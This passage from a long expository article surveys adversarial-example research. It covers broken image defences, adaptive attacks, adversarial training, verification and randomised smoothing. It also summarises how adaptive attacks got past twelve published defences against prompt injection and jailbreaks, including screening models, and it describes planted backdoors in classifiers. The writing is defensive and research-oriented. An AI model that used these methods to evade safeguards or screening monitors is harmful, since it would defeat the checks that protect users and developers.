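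The centre gives the example of a detector that counts an output as catastrophic only if it is too large in 20 particular directions at once. If analysis of the network shows that the output is too large in each direction on one input in 100, and the 20 events are independent, the failure rate is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is too low to measure by sampling. The estimate depends heavily on independence, because if the 20 events always occurred together, the true rate would be one in 100.

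A more general method starts with a distribution over inputs and approximates, layer by layer, the distribution of the network's internal values. In the simplest version, each distribution is Gaussian, and the calculation passes its mean and covariance to the next layer. The last layer then gives a probability of failure without anyone running the network on a bad input. But a Gaussian fitted to typical behaviour can be badly wrong about rare events, which are the ones that matter here. The method also needs a reliable detector of catastrophic outputs, which the centre does not know how to build. When the centre published the proposal, its methods had not beaten importance sampling in its experiments.

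## Defences, and why a failed attack proves little

When an attack finds a bad input, we learn that finding one takes no more effort than the attacker used. A failed attack shows only that this attack did not work with its particular settings and budget. Another might succeed, possibly with less effort. Carlini and Wagner say that attacks give an upper bound on a network's robustness and proofs give a lower bound. Proofs are much harder to produce, but a weak attack gives an upper bound too high to be useful.

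Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one working attack is enough to show that a defence can fail, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Papers that propose a defence often report only that known attacks failed against it. Carlini, in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, compares this with a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. If someone breaks one shift, the defender can switch to another, and after using all 26 can move on to any substitution of letters, of which there are 26! (about 4 × 10^26). Each switch stops the previous attack, but the cipher is never secure. Carlini wrote that well over half of the more than 200 defence papers then available already offered a defence that worked against attackers limited to existing methods.

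### Defensive distillation

One of the most promising early defences changed how a network converts its logits Z into probabilities. The usual formula, called softmax, can include a temperature T:

probability of label i = exp(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. In defensive distillation, the developer trains a network at a high T, typically 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. A second network of the same size then learns to reproduce those probabilities, also at T = 100, but runs at T = 1 when used. The method's inventors hoped that learning from labels such as "80% a 7, 20% a 1" would reduce overfitting and remove the blind spots that attackers exploit.

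Defensive distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to 0.5% in its inventors' tests. Two of the inventors, Papernot and McDaniel, reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) that it also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why the attacks failed. A network trained at T = 100 must produce logits about 100 times larger to give equally confident answers. When the temperature returns to 1, the logits stay large, and the computer rounds the gradient to zero. An attacker can avoid this by dividing the logits by 100 before computing the gradient. With that and two other minor changes, an attack that had succeeded on 0.45% of MNIST digits succeeded on 96.4%, changing 36 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on an ordinary network 86%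 of the time, changing 45 pixels. The comparison is a little unfair because the attack had been adjusted to work on distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

A month later, Carlini and Wagner published stronger attacks that succeeded on every image. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. Against an older attack, a higher temperature seemed to protect the network, as the defence's inventors had found. Under the new L2 attack, temperature had no effect on the average distance to an adversarial example (the correlation was −0.05). Carlini and Wagner's conclusion that distillation adds almost no value is slightly too strong for CIFAR-10, where distillation raised the average L2 distortion needed to reach a random wrong label from 0.33 to 0.60, though even 0.60 is only about 0.01 per pixel value.

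Distillation had made one attack almost 200 times less likely to succeed, but an attacker could undo that protection with little more than a division. Carlini and Wagner therefore advise anyone who sees an attack fail to find out why, since the reason may be superficial.

### Gradients that defences hide

OpenAI use the term gradient masking for defences that deprive the attacker of a useful gradient but don't remove the inputs that fool the model. They found that training a network to resist attacks can easily cause gradient masking by accident. Adversarial examples built using another model often fooled such a network even when a direct attack on it failed.

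Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that were claimed, without proof, to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the researchers got past six of these completely and one partly.

Some of the defences contained a step that has no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged. The attackers ran the defence unaltered to get its output, but computed the gradient as if that step were a similar, smooth function.

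Other defences used randomness. One resized each image at random and added a random border before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one draw was of little use for the next. The attackers therefore averaged the gradient over many draws. The defence's inventors had considered a similar attack but dismissed it as "computationally impossible".

The remaining defences first cleaned up the image with a long calculation, and the gradient vanished or exploded when passing back through its steps. A smooth approximation of the whole calculation was enough to defeat one of these defences, PixelDefend.

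The table shows each defence's accuracy under attack, in per cent, as its inventors reported it and as Athalye and colleagues measured it within the original paper's attack limits.

| Defence | Reported by its inventors | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80 | 30 |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches or smoothed pixels | Over 60 | 0 |
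| Random resizing and borders | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | 46 | 9 |

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of hidden gradients. All of them are results that should not occur if the attack is searching properly:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps, although the longer attack should be strictly stronger.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
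- Random sampling within the limit, with 100,000 points or more, finds bad inputs where the gradient search finds none.
- Raising the limit on the perturbation does not raise the success rate.
- With no limit at all, the attack still fails on some images, although the attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class.

The evaluation of thermometer encoding already showed one of these signs. Examples transferred from another network lowered the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while the inventors' white-box attack left it at 80%. Mądry's MNIST network showed a milder version in Croce and Hein's tests, where the gradient-free Square Attack did slightly better than the gradient-based Auto-PGD. These signs can reveal a bad evaluation, but a defence that shows none of them may still have masked gradients.

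Christiano's measure counts hidden gradients as security for as long as they hinder attackers. Athalye and colleagues reject this, writing that a network that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second. By his measure, the ten-second network is ten times harder to attack, but the disagreement matters little at this scale because ten seconds of computation would not stop an attacker.

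Carlini (2019) used attackers' success rates to show how far machine learning falls short of the security standards of other fields. Cryptographers aim to limit an attacker's chance of success to 2^−128 and consider a cipher broken at 2^−127. For computer systems, the corresponding figures are 2^−32 and 2^−20. In machine learning, a good defence lets through about half of attacks, and researchers call it broken when all of them succeed.

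### Attacks built for the defence

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defender has completely specified the defence, using everything known about it. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can adapt the attack again.

Researchers took up this advice quickly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, most of which had been through such tests, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. For most, accuracy fell to that of an undefended network. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so this result does not estimate how often defences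 fail in general. But they reported on every defence they had initially selected, so they left none out for holding up.

The inventors had often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own. Others had maximised a loss that did not reliably indicate whether an attack had succeeded, so even a perfect search for the highest loss could have missed an adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

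One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image then make the output jump, which is meant to ruin the gradient. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack and also records any lower accuracy found by other means. It lists one k-winners-take-all network with a robust accuracy of 18.5% under AutoAttack, but a search that included 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced this to 7.4%. On a different network with the same defence, Tramèr's group reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%.

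Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. If so, a fair test takes the time of someone skilled enough to devise the attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested how much of this work an AI agent could do. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of 24 defences whose code had been written as teaching exercises, but did less well on code from real research projects. That model dates from 2024, so the result is a low estimate of what current agents can do. It shows that at least part of the job can be automated, which would reduce the expert time needed for both thorough testing and real attacks.

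### Training on a fresh attack at every step

The two defences that Athalye and colleagues could not push below their claimed accuracy both used adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss. Adversarial training, in the version by Mądry and colleagues, minimises the average of the worst loss that a permitted perturbation δ can cause:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

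The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is training. For each batch of images, PGD searches for the most damaging perturbations, and the developer then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. For the next batch, PGD searches again, this time against the updated network. Memorising a fixed set of bad inputs is therefore not enough, and a trick that defeats only weak searches is less likely to help.

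Mądry's CIFAR-10 network has held up well since its developers tested it. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy at almost the same limit, and RobustBench now lists 44.04%. Athalye and colleagues also note that the original evaluation had checked for all five warning signs. The evidence still comes from failed attacks, but the attackers were skilled, had full access and had broken most of the other defences they tried.

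How well adversarial training works depends heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training fell to 30% accuracy, below the 47% of Mądry's network, which lacked the encoding, because its training used a weaker attack. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in several later defences. Adding a new component to adversarial training often left a network less robust than adversarial training alone, because the component interfered with the training attack.

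Adversarial training with the usual ten steps of PGD takes about nine times as much computation per training step as ordinary training. It has also tended to make networks less accurate on unaltered images, as the RobustBench figures show. These are percentages for CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changed by at most 8/255.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack | Lowest known robust accuracy |
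|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| Stable neural ODE (2021) | 93.73 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| Leading entry (2024) | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |

Mądry's network lost more than seven points of ordinary accuracy compared with standard training, while the leading network loses about one. Much of this progress came from bigger networks and far more training images, most of them synthetic. MeanSparse would rank first if only AutoAttack counted, but an attack that replaced its special component with a smooth approximation lowered its score by two points. The stable neural ODE lost seven points when it was tested on adversarial examples made for the network it was based on.

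The protection also works mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. Athalye and colleagues warn that training on L-infinity perturbations gives only limited robustness under other norms. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.74. Turning one black pixel white gives almost the same norm, 1.73, but the training attack can never produce that change, so the network is not trained to resist it. Mądry's MNIST network was also not trained on Gaussian noise, in which it did worse than an ordinary network.

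### A ceiling near 90%

The leading network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether more computation would solve the problem, at least for small photographs. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the results. For images of perfect quality it is

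loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. Images of lower quality change both B and E.

Converted into accuracy, the formula predicts that robustness will level off at about 90%, however large the network and its training set. Reaching human level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The best network had used a little over 10^21 operations. These estimates are rough at best, because they extrapolate a curve across nine orders of magnitude. The curve also describes only one family of training methods, so a better method could beat it. Still, it is strong evidence against relying on scale alone.

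Human performance also turned out to be about 90%. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network, and estimated that the original label no longer fitted about 10% of all attacked images. For example, one altered picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to the participants. If this estimate is right, more than a third of the 26% of test images counted as failures for the leading network may not be failures. Goodfellow wanted the limit on perturbations to be small enough to preserve the right answer, but 8/255 seems too large for some CIFAR-10 images.

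Even the leading network is easy to attack in Christiano's sense. An attacker who runs AutoAttack on one image after another finds a failure after about four images on average, or about six if images with doubtful labels don't count.

### Twelve defences for language models

Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone else tries to make the model act against its user's wishes by planting text in a web page, e-mail or file that the model will read.

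In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that most research on defences against these attacks no longer used adaptive testing. Researchers reused fixed lists of attacks that had worked on older models, or ran generic automated attacks with little compute. The group, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each.

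Their automated attacks all work in a loop that proposes inputs, scores the results and uses the scores to propose better ones. One version follows gradients, another trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write the inputs, and a third has a language model vary the most successful inputs found so far. The group also ran an online contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work and checked the successful attacks by hand.

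| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
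| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate model screens the text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate model screens the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Over 80% |
| MELON | Checks whether the text triggers the same actions during an unrelated task | 95% |

Most of the original papers reported success rates near zero. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1% of a standard fixed set of attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. Data Sentinel's figure measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's, and it was about the same as for a model with no defence.

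These rates are not comparable across defences, because each defence faced the tests from its own paper and sometimes other tests. Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. The automated search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with a full description of the defence.

The three defences that train on attacks failed for a reason already known from work on images. They used attacks that were weak or prepared in advance, whereas Mądry's method runs a new search against the current network at every training step. Doing the same for language models is difficult because text can't be changed in the small, smooth steps that gradient methods rely on. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on text unreliable. Their automated search succeeded on 69% of a selected set of test cases, while the human contestants together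 succeeded on all of them. A failed automated attack is therefore even weaker evidence of security for a language model than for an image classifier.

The paper provides convincing evidence that the earlier figures were wrong, but little evidence of how much effort an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computation and say they were not studying how hard each defence is to break. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as in cryptography, but they don't consider it secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. They also think screening models are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers with few resources spent on the defence.

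In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that even a successful attack is now difficult to recognise. An image classifier's answer is right or wrong, but people often disagree about whether a piece of text is harmful, so researchers commonly use another language model as the judge. Some of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless. An attack that fools the target may also fool the judge, and so appear to have failed. In the extreme case, a defence could use the same judge to block bad outputs and would get a perfect score, because it would block every output that the judge would count as harmful.

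This weakens the upper bounds too. If the judge wrongly counts a harmless answer as a failure of the model, the money spent on getting that answer isn't an upper bound on the cost of a successful attack. And if a company updates its model without announcing it, as Rando and colleagues say many do, a cost measured last month may no longer apply.

Rando and colleagues also report opposing views, including that jailbreaks may be a simpler problem than adversarial images, because the model only has to avoid certain behaviour in every context, whereas a classifier has to choose the correct label each time. That might make a good defence easier to build, but it would not make a failed attack more informative, because the attacker can still submit any text. For scientific work, Rando and colleagues recommend narrower problems with precise definitions, like the limits on pixel changes that made it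 possible to compare image classifiers.

### Failures that testing never reaches

Even if the attacks are good, the judge is reliable, and developers fix every failure they find, that might not be enough, as Christiano explained in February 2018. If it takes 2^N seconds to find the Nth failure, then no amount of testing will find them all, and each extra failure takes as long to find as all the previous ones together.

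A year is a little under 2^25 seconds, so testers would find 24 failures in one year and 25 in two. If a million copies of the system then ran for a year, and ordinary use turned up failures at the same rate as testing, users would run into about 20 that the testers had never seen. Christiano expected the real world to produce far more varied situations than any training procedure, so he thought it would inevitably produce kinds of failure that testers could not.

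This objection is serious if the goal is to remove every failure, but weaker if the goal is to make failures hard to find. In the same example, fixing the first 24 failures raises the time needed to find one from two seconds to just over a year, as long as the fixes create no new failures. By Christiano's measure, that is a huge gain in security. However, the 2^N rate applies to a particular search method. Defensive distillation also seemed to have made failures very rare, until a different search method found them.

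In reply to his own argument, Christiano proposed making the tester's job easier than a real attacker's. Testers could use tools that reveal what is happening inside the network, or change some of its internal values directly without finding an input that produces them. They could also count it as a failure if the network's internal workings merely suggest that it would behave catastrophically in some other situation.

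The policies with one bad string out of 2^40 show why this helps. Without hints about which string is bad, a tester learns almost nothing from 41 harmless answers. But suppose the tester can look inside the policy and read how many bits of each queried string match the bad one. Then 41 queries are enough to find the bad string if it exists, so 41 harmless answers would rule it out.

Testers who can set a network's internal values however they like can make any network fail, even a perfectly safe one. Their freedom has to cover everything that could happen naturally without going too far beyond it. Christiano also warned against training repeatedly on the failures that such tools reveal, because this could remove the failures people can understand and leave the others. The accidental gradient masking that OpenAI described is a similar problem, since training makes the search fail but leaves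 the bad inputs in place.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, written with guidance from Christiano, applies this approach to AI systems that perform well in training but would behave unacceptably on some input after deployment. Christiano also saw a connection with formal proofs. If the tester's enlarged set of options includes every real input and is simple enough to search completely, a complete search that finds no failure proves that there is none.

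## Proving a minimum attack cost

An attack gives only an upper limit on the computation needed to find a bad input. A lower limit requires a proof that a region contains no bad inputs, or that any it does contain would take too long to find. Researchers have proved that there are no bad inputs around many individual images, but only for small changes to each image. Cryptographers rely on secrets that exist but take too long to find, and the same approach has so far worked for classifiers only in specially constructed cases.

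### Checking every case

A certificate is a proof that no bad input exists within a stated set of inputs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed how a program can produce one for a network of ReLUs, units that either pass their input through or output zero. Once the program assumes which of the two each unit does, the network becomes linear. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, can then determine whether any input that fits those assumptions is bad. But 300 units allow up to 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90, and Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete.

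Their program, Reluplex, avoids checking most of the combinations. It searches for a bad input while letting some units break the ReLU rule, then repairs those units one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. By the time it had split about 10% of the units, the limits it had worked out often determined which case applied to each of the others.

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and advises whether to turn. Earlier checks of the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if all of them had gone well, they would have been evidence only that the failure rate was below about one in 500,000. Reluplex covered every possible encounter of a given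 kind. For 41 of the networks, it proved that the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. These proofs took about 110 hours in total, and the program ran out of time on the other four networks.

A proof takes much longer as the region it covers grows. For one input, Reluplex took six seconds to rule out harmful changes of up to 0.01 and four hours to rule out harmful changes of up to 0.1.

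### Bounding what a network can output

Later programs rely more on calculating limits for each unit. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two units that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output that adds them. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's value is between 0 and 1, so the simplest upper limit on the sum is 2, which is too loose to prove this. The true maximum is 1, because the two units are never positive at the same time.

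The program can discover this by splitting the problem. If x is at least 0, the second unit outputs zero and the total is at most 1, and the same holds the other way round if x is at most 0. It can also limit each unit by a straight line in x instead of a constant:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x's cancel, and the proof needs no splitting. Linear bound propagation carries lines like these through the network layer by layer. If the resulting bounds are still too loose, a method called branch and bound splits the problem into parts and calculates tighter bounds for each.

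*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that programs combining the two methods again did best in this year's contest. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also produced the figures below for six classifiers whose training was meant to make them robust and easier to verify. It had 1,000 seconds per image, with 10,000 test images for each network. All results are percentages. TinyImageNet is a collection of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes.

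| Images and limit per value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7 | 34.6 | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9 | 28.4 | 4.0 |

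Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the program proves that no permitted change alters the label. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy. For the wide network at 2/255, robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, because the program left many images undecided.

At 8/255, the leading adversarially trained network on RobustBench keeps 73.7% accuracy under the strongest attacks tried on it, 38 points more than the best certified figure in the table. Weak proofs explain hardly any of that gap, since α,β-CROWN left only 1.3% of images undecided. The networks themselves differ, because training for provable robustness brought ordinary accuracy down to 57%, compared with 94% for the leading network. The leading network may be much more robust than anything in the table, but the evidence is still that attacks have failed.

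Network size is one obstacle to closing the gap. The contest's largest network has 138 million parameters, but some of the 18 test cases for that network let the attacker change only one pixel. The contest's networks for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, have at most 3.8 million parameters, and its two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 each.

A certificate's reliability also depends on the program that issues it. Ladner and colleagues include test cases with hidden bad inputs that PGD has trouble finding, to catch programs that wrongly report a proof. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample, compared with one from the winner.

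### Randomised smoothing

A different approach works for networks of any size, because it never looks inside them. In randomised smoothing, the developer replaces a classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, which adds Gaussian noise to the image many times and returns the label that f gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much protection this gives. If f gives the top label to noisy copies with a probability of at least p_A, and any other label with a probability of at most p_B, then g gives the same label to every image within an L2 distance of

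R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ again turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

Ford's formula for the distance to the nearest error gives the same 1.16 for an ordinary classifier that gets 1% of noisy copies wrong. This is an estimate, because the formula assumes a flat boundary between right and wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues showed that a flat boundary is the worst case for the smoothed classifier g, so for g the distance is guaranteed. They also proved that the two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

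Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so g estimates them from samples, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. By the 3/p rule, 300 noisy copies that all get the same label are enough for 95% confidence that p_A is at least 0.99. Doubling the radius to about 2.4 with the same noise requires a p_A of 0.999999, and therefore about 3 million copies. Stronger noise also increases the radius, but it obscures more of the image.

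On ImageNet in 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. An adversarially trained network that Croce and Hein tested a year later had 28.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 3. Goodfellow pointed out in 2018 that the certificates of every certified defence then available held only for one norm and one limit on the size of the change, so these defences, like adversarial training, were weak against other kinds of change.

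A correct certificate holds against every attacker within its region. That answers Wei Dai's objection that nobody knows how to write "no smarter than" into a security proof, because the proof doesn't depend on the attacker's intelligence. The certificate doesn't establish a minimum attack cost outside that region. An attacker who can choose the image can also look for one without a certificate, and about two in three images lack one for the CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255.

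### Verification as the dual of an attack

In optimisation, the problem of finding the largest possible value has a dual, which is to find the smallest upper limit one can prove. In February 2018, Christiano described verification as the dual of attack. An attacker looks for one input on which the policy behaves badly. The dual object is a list of all inputs, with a check that the policy behaves acceptably on each. Both tasks are exponentially hard in general, since the list is exponentially long.

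The proof can be much shorter if, as in the tests Christiano proposed, the attacker gets more freedom than any real one has. In the network with two ReLUs, the simplest calculation in effect let an imaginary attacker set both units to 1 at once, which no real input can do. Even this attacker can't push the output above 2, which is easy to prove. If the task had been to keep the output below 3, that would have completed the proof for every real input without checking any of them individually. The imaginary attacker was too powerful for the target of 1.5, so the straight lines took away some of its extra freedom.

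These proofs require an exact definition of bad behaviour. For a labelled photograph, bad behaviour means giving a nearby image a different label. The aircraft networks needed rules written by experts, and one of the rules was wrong even though the networks have only five inputs. That rule said "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-scoring option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice.

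Language makes the problem much harder. One set of tests in the verification contest concerns questions such as whether a user is talking to a robot. Its designers rewrote each sentence in several ways, converted every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier has to prove that a small network gives every point in the box the same label. The proof is exact for the box, but another way of asking the question may fall outside it, and most points inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

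Christiano thought specification looked at first like a fatal problem for a system that gives advice or takes actions. He suggested using a slow, trusted model of the human judge as the definition of bad behaviour. The model can be slow because it's needed only during verification, but someone still has to make it trustworthy. He also suggested extending a detector of catastrophic behaviour to judge the impossible situations that the imaginary attacker creates. He found none of his suggestions satisfactory alone. A commenter objected that verification methods usually assume unlimited fast access to the definition, whereas human judgement is expensive to consult. Christiano replied that the extra cost might be modest if the property is easy to satisfy and the task itself is hard to learn.

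### Bits of security

Every encrypted message has a key that opens it, so its security depends on how long that key takes to find. Cryptographers say that a system has k bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^k operations. A good cipher with a 128-bit key has about 128 bits of security, because an attacker can do little better than try the keys one by one. Trying them all at a billion billion keys a second would take about 10 trillion years.

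The same scale works for policies. The silent policy, which fails on one string out of 2^40 and gives no hints, has about 39 bits of security, and the leaky one that takes 41 queries has about five. An attacker who runs AutoAttack on one image after another needs fewer than 8,000 gradient steps on average to fool the leading CIFAR-10 network, so the network has at most 13 bits. A gradient step takes far more computation than testing a key, so these numbers are comparable only if their units are stated, but the network is far less secure than a cipher in any unit.

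A system's security in bits reflects the best known attack, not a proven minimum, so it drops when someone finds a better one. The same is true of a classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack. Cryptographers have better grounds for confidence because they can often prove that any efficient attack on a system would also solve a well-studied mathematical problem, such as finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). Decades of failed attempts to solve that problem are then evidence for the security of every system built on it. That the problem is hard is still an assumption, and proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP.

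Nothing comparable supports the robustness of an ordinary image classifier. But Goodfellow recommended in 2018 that security researchers stop judging models by their error rate alone. He wrote that if two models make equally many mistakes, the one whose mistakes are harder to find is preferable. Christiano's measure is based on the same preference.

### Bad inputs that exist but are out of reach

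It is easy to build a network whose bad inputs are as hard to find as the answer to a puzzle. The verification contest includes 100 networks that each encode a logical formula with up to 100 true-or-false variables. Finding a bad input means finding values for the variables that make the formula true, but these networks do nothing useful.

In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) asked whether a classifier that does a real task could have the same protection. They started with any classifier that is accurate but easy to fool by changing a few entries of its input, and added a digital signature to each input. A digital signature is a short code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone can check with a public key. The new classifier rejects any input whose signature is invalid and otherwise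 gives the old classifier's answer.

An attacker who alters the image now needs a valid signature for the altered image, and forging one is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. Altering only the signature doesn't help, because the image and its correct label stay the same. Adversarial examples still exist, though, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature until one worked. In the final version, each input has its own pair of keys and includes the public key. Garg and colleagues encode the public key with so much redundancy that an attacker can't substitute another without exceeding the limit on alterations.

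A classifier can be hard to attack even without the option to reject inputs. In another constructed task, the classifier must always answer, and attackers with limited computation almost never succeed. Attackers with unlimited computation make it wrong about half the time, as often as if it were guessing between the two labels.

They also proved a converse. If limited attackers do significantly worse than unlimited ones on a task whose examples can be generated efficiently, then one can also generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution that no efficient program can find. Any such gap therefore depends on the same sort of assumption as cryptography.

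The construction shows that the gap is possible, but its security comes entirely from the signature, which authenticates the input and leaves the old classifier as easy to fool as before. A photograph of a road sign has no signature, and a camera that signed its pictures would also sign a picture of a sign with stickers on it. Garg and colleagues answer that there are exponentially many ways to alter a long input, so natural tasks might also have bad inputs that are hard to find. In image classifiers, though, attackers can usually find them easily by following gradients. Two of these researchers had also proved that an efficient search can find adversarial examples when the entries of an input are independent and the attacker is limited only in how many entries it can change.

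### When the defender's task is too hard

Limits on computation can also hurt the defender. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why known classifiers are easy to fool: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right method. They argue against the data explanation. Under a standard assumption about the data, relatively few examples are enough to identify a robust classifier if one exists, although the search may take exponential time.

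Computation can be the obstacle to robustness. In one constructed task with two classes, a simple linear classifier can be learned quickly, and a robust classifier exists. But no efficient algorithm can find a robust one if it learns only from averages over the data, each with a small error. Most standard training methods, including gradient descent, learn this way. Even if the errors were exponentially small, the algorithm would need exponentially many averages.

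The restriction to averages left open whether some other kind of algorithm could succeed. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues removed that restriction in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018) by constructing a task that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, is hard for every efficient algorithm. The robust classifier for this task can withstand changes about as large as the inputs.

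The theorems on the difficulty of training a robust classifier use artificial tasks, and there is no proof that recognising photographs is hard in the same way. If it were, every classifier that developers could feasibly train would misclassify some inputs close to ordinary ones. The theorems still wouldn't establish how hard those inputs are to find, because they only cover the difficulty of training.

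### A classifier with a secret key

In Garg's construction, the holder of the signing key could fool the classifier as easily as anyone could fool the original. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues turn this into an attack in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a backdoor key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, for example to the last digits of the requested amount.

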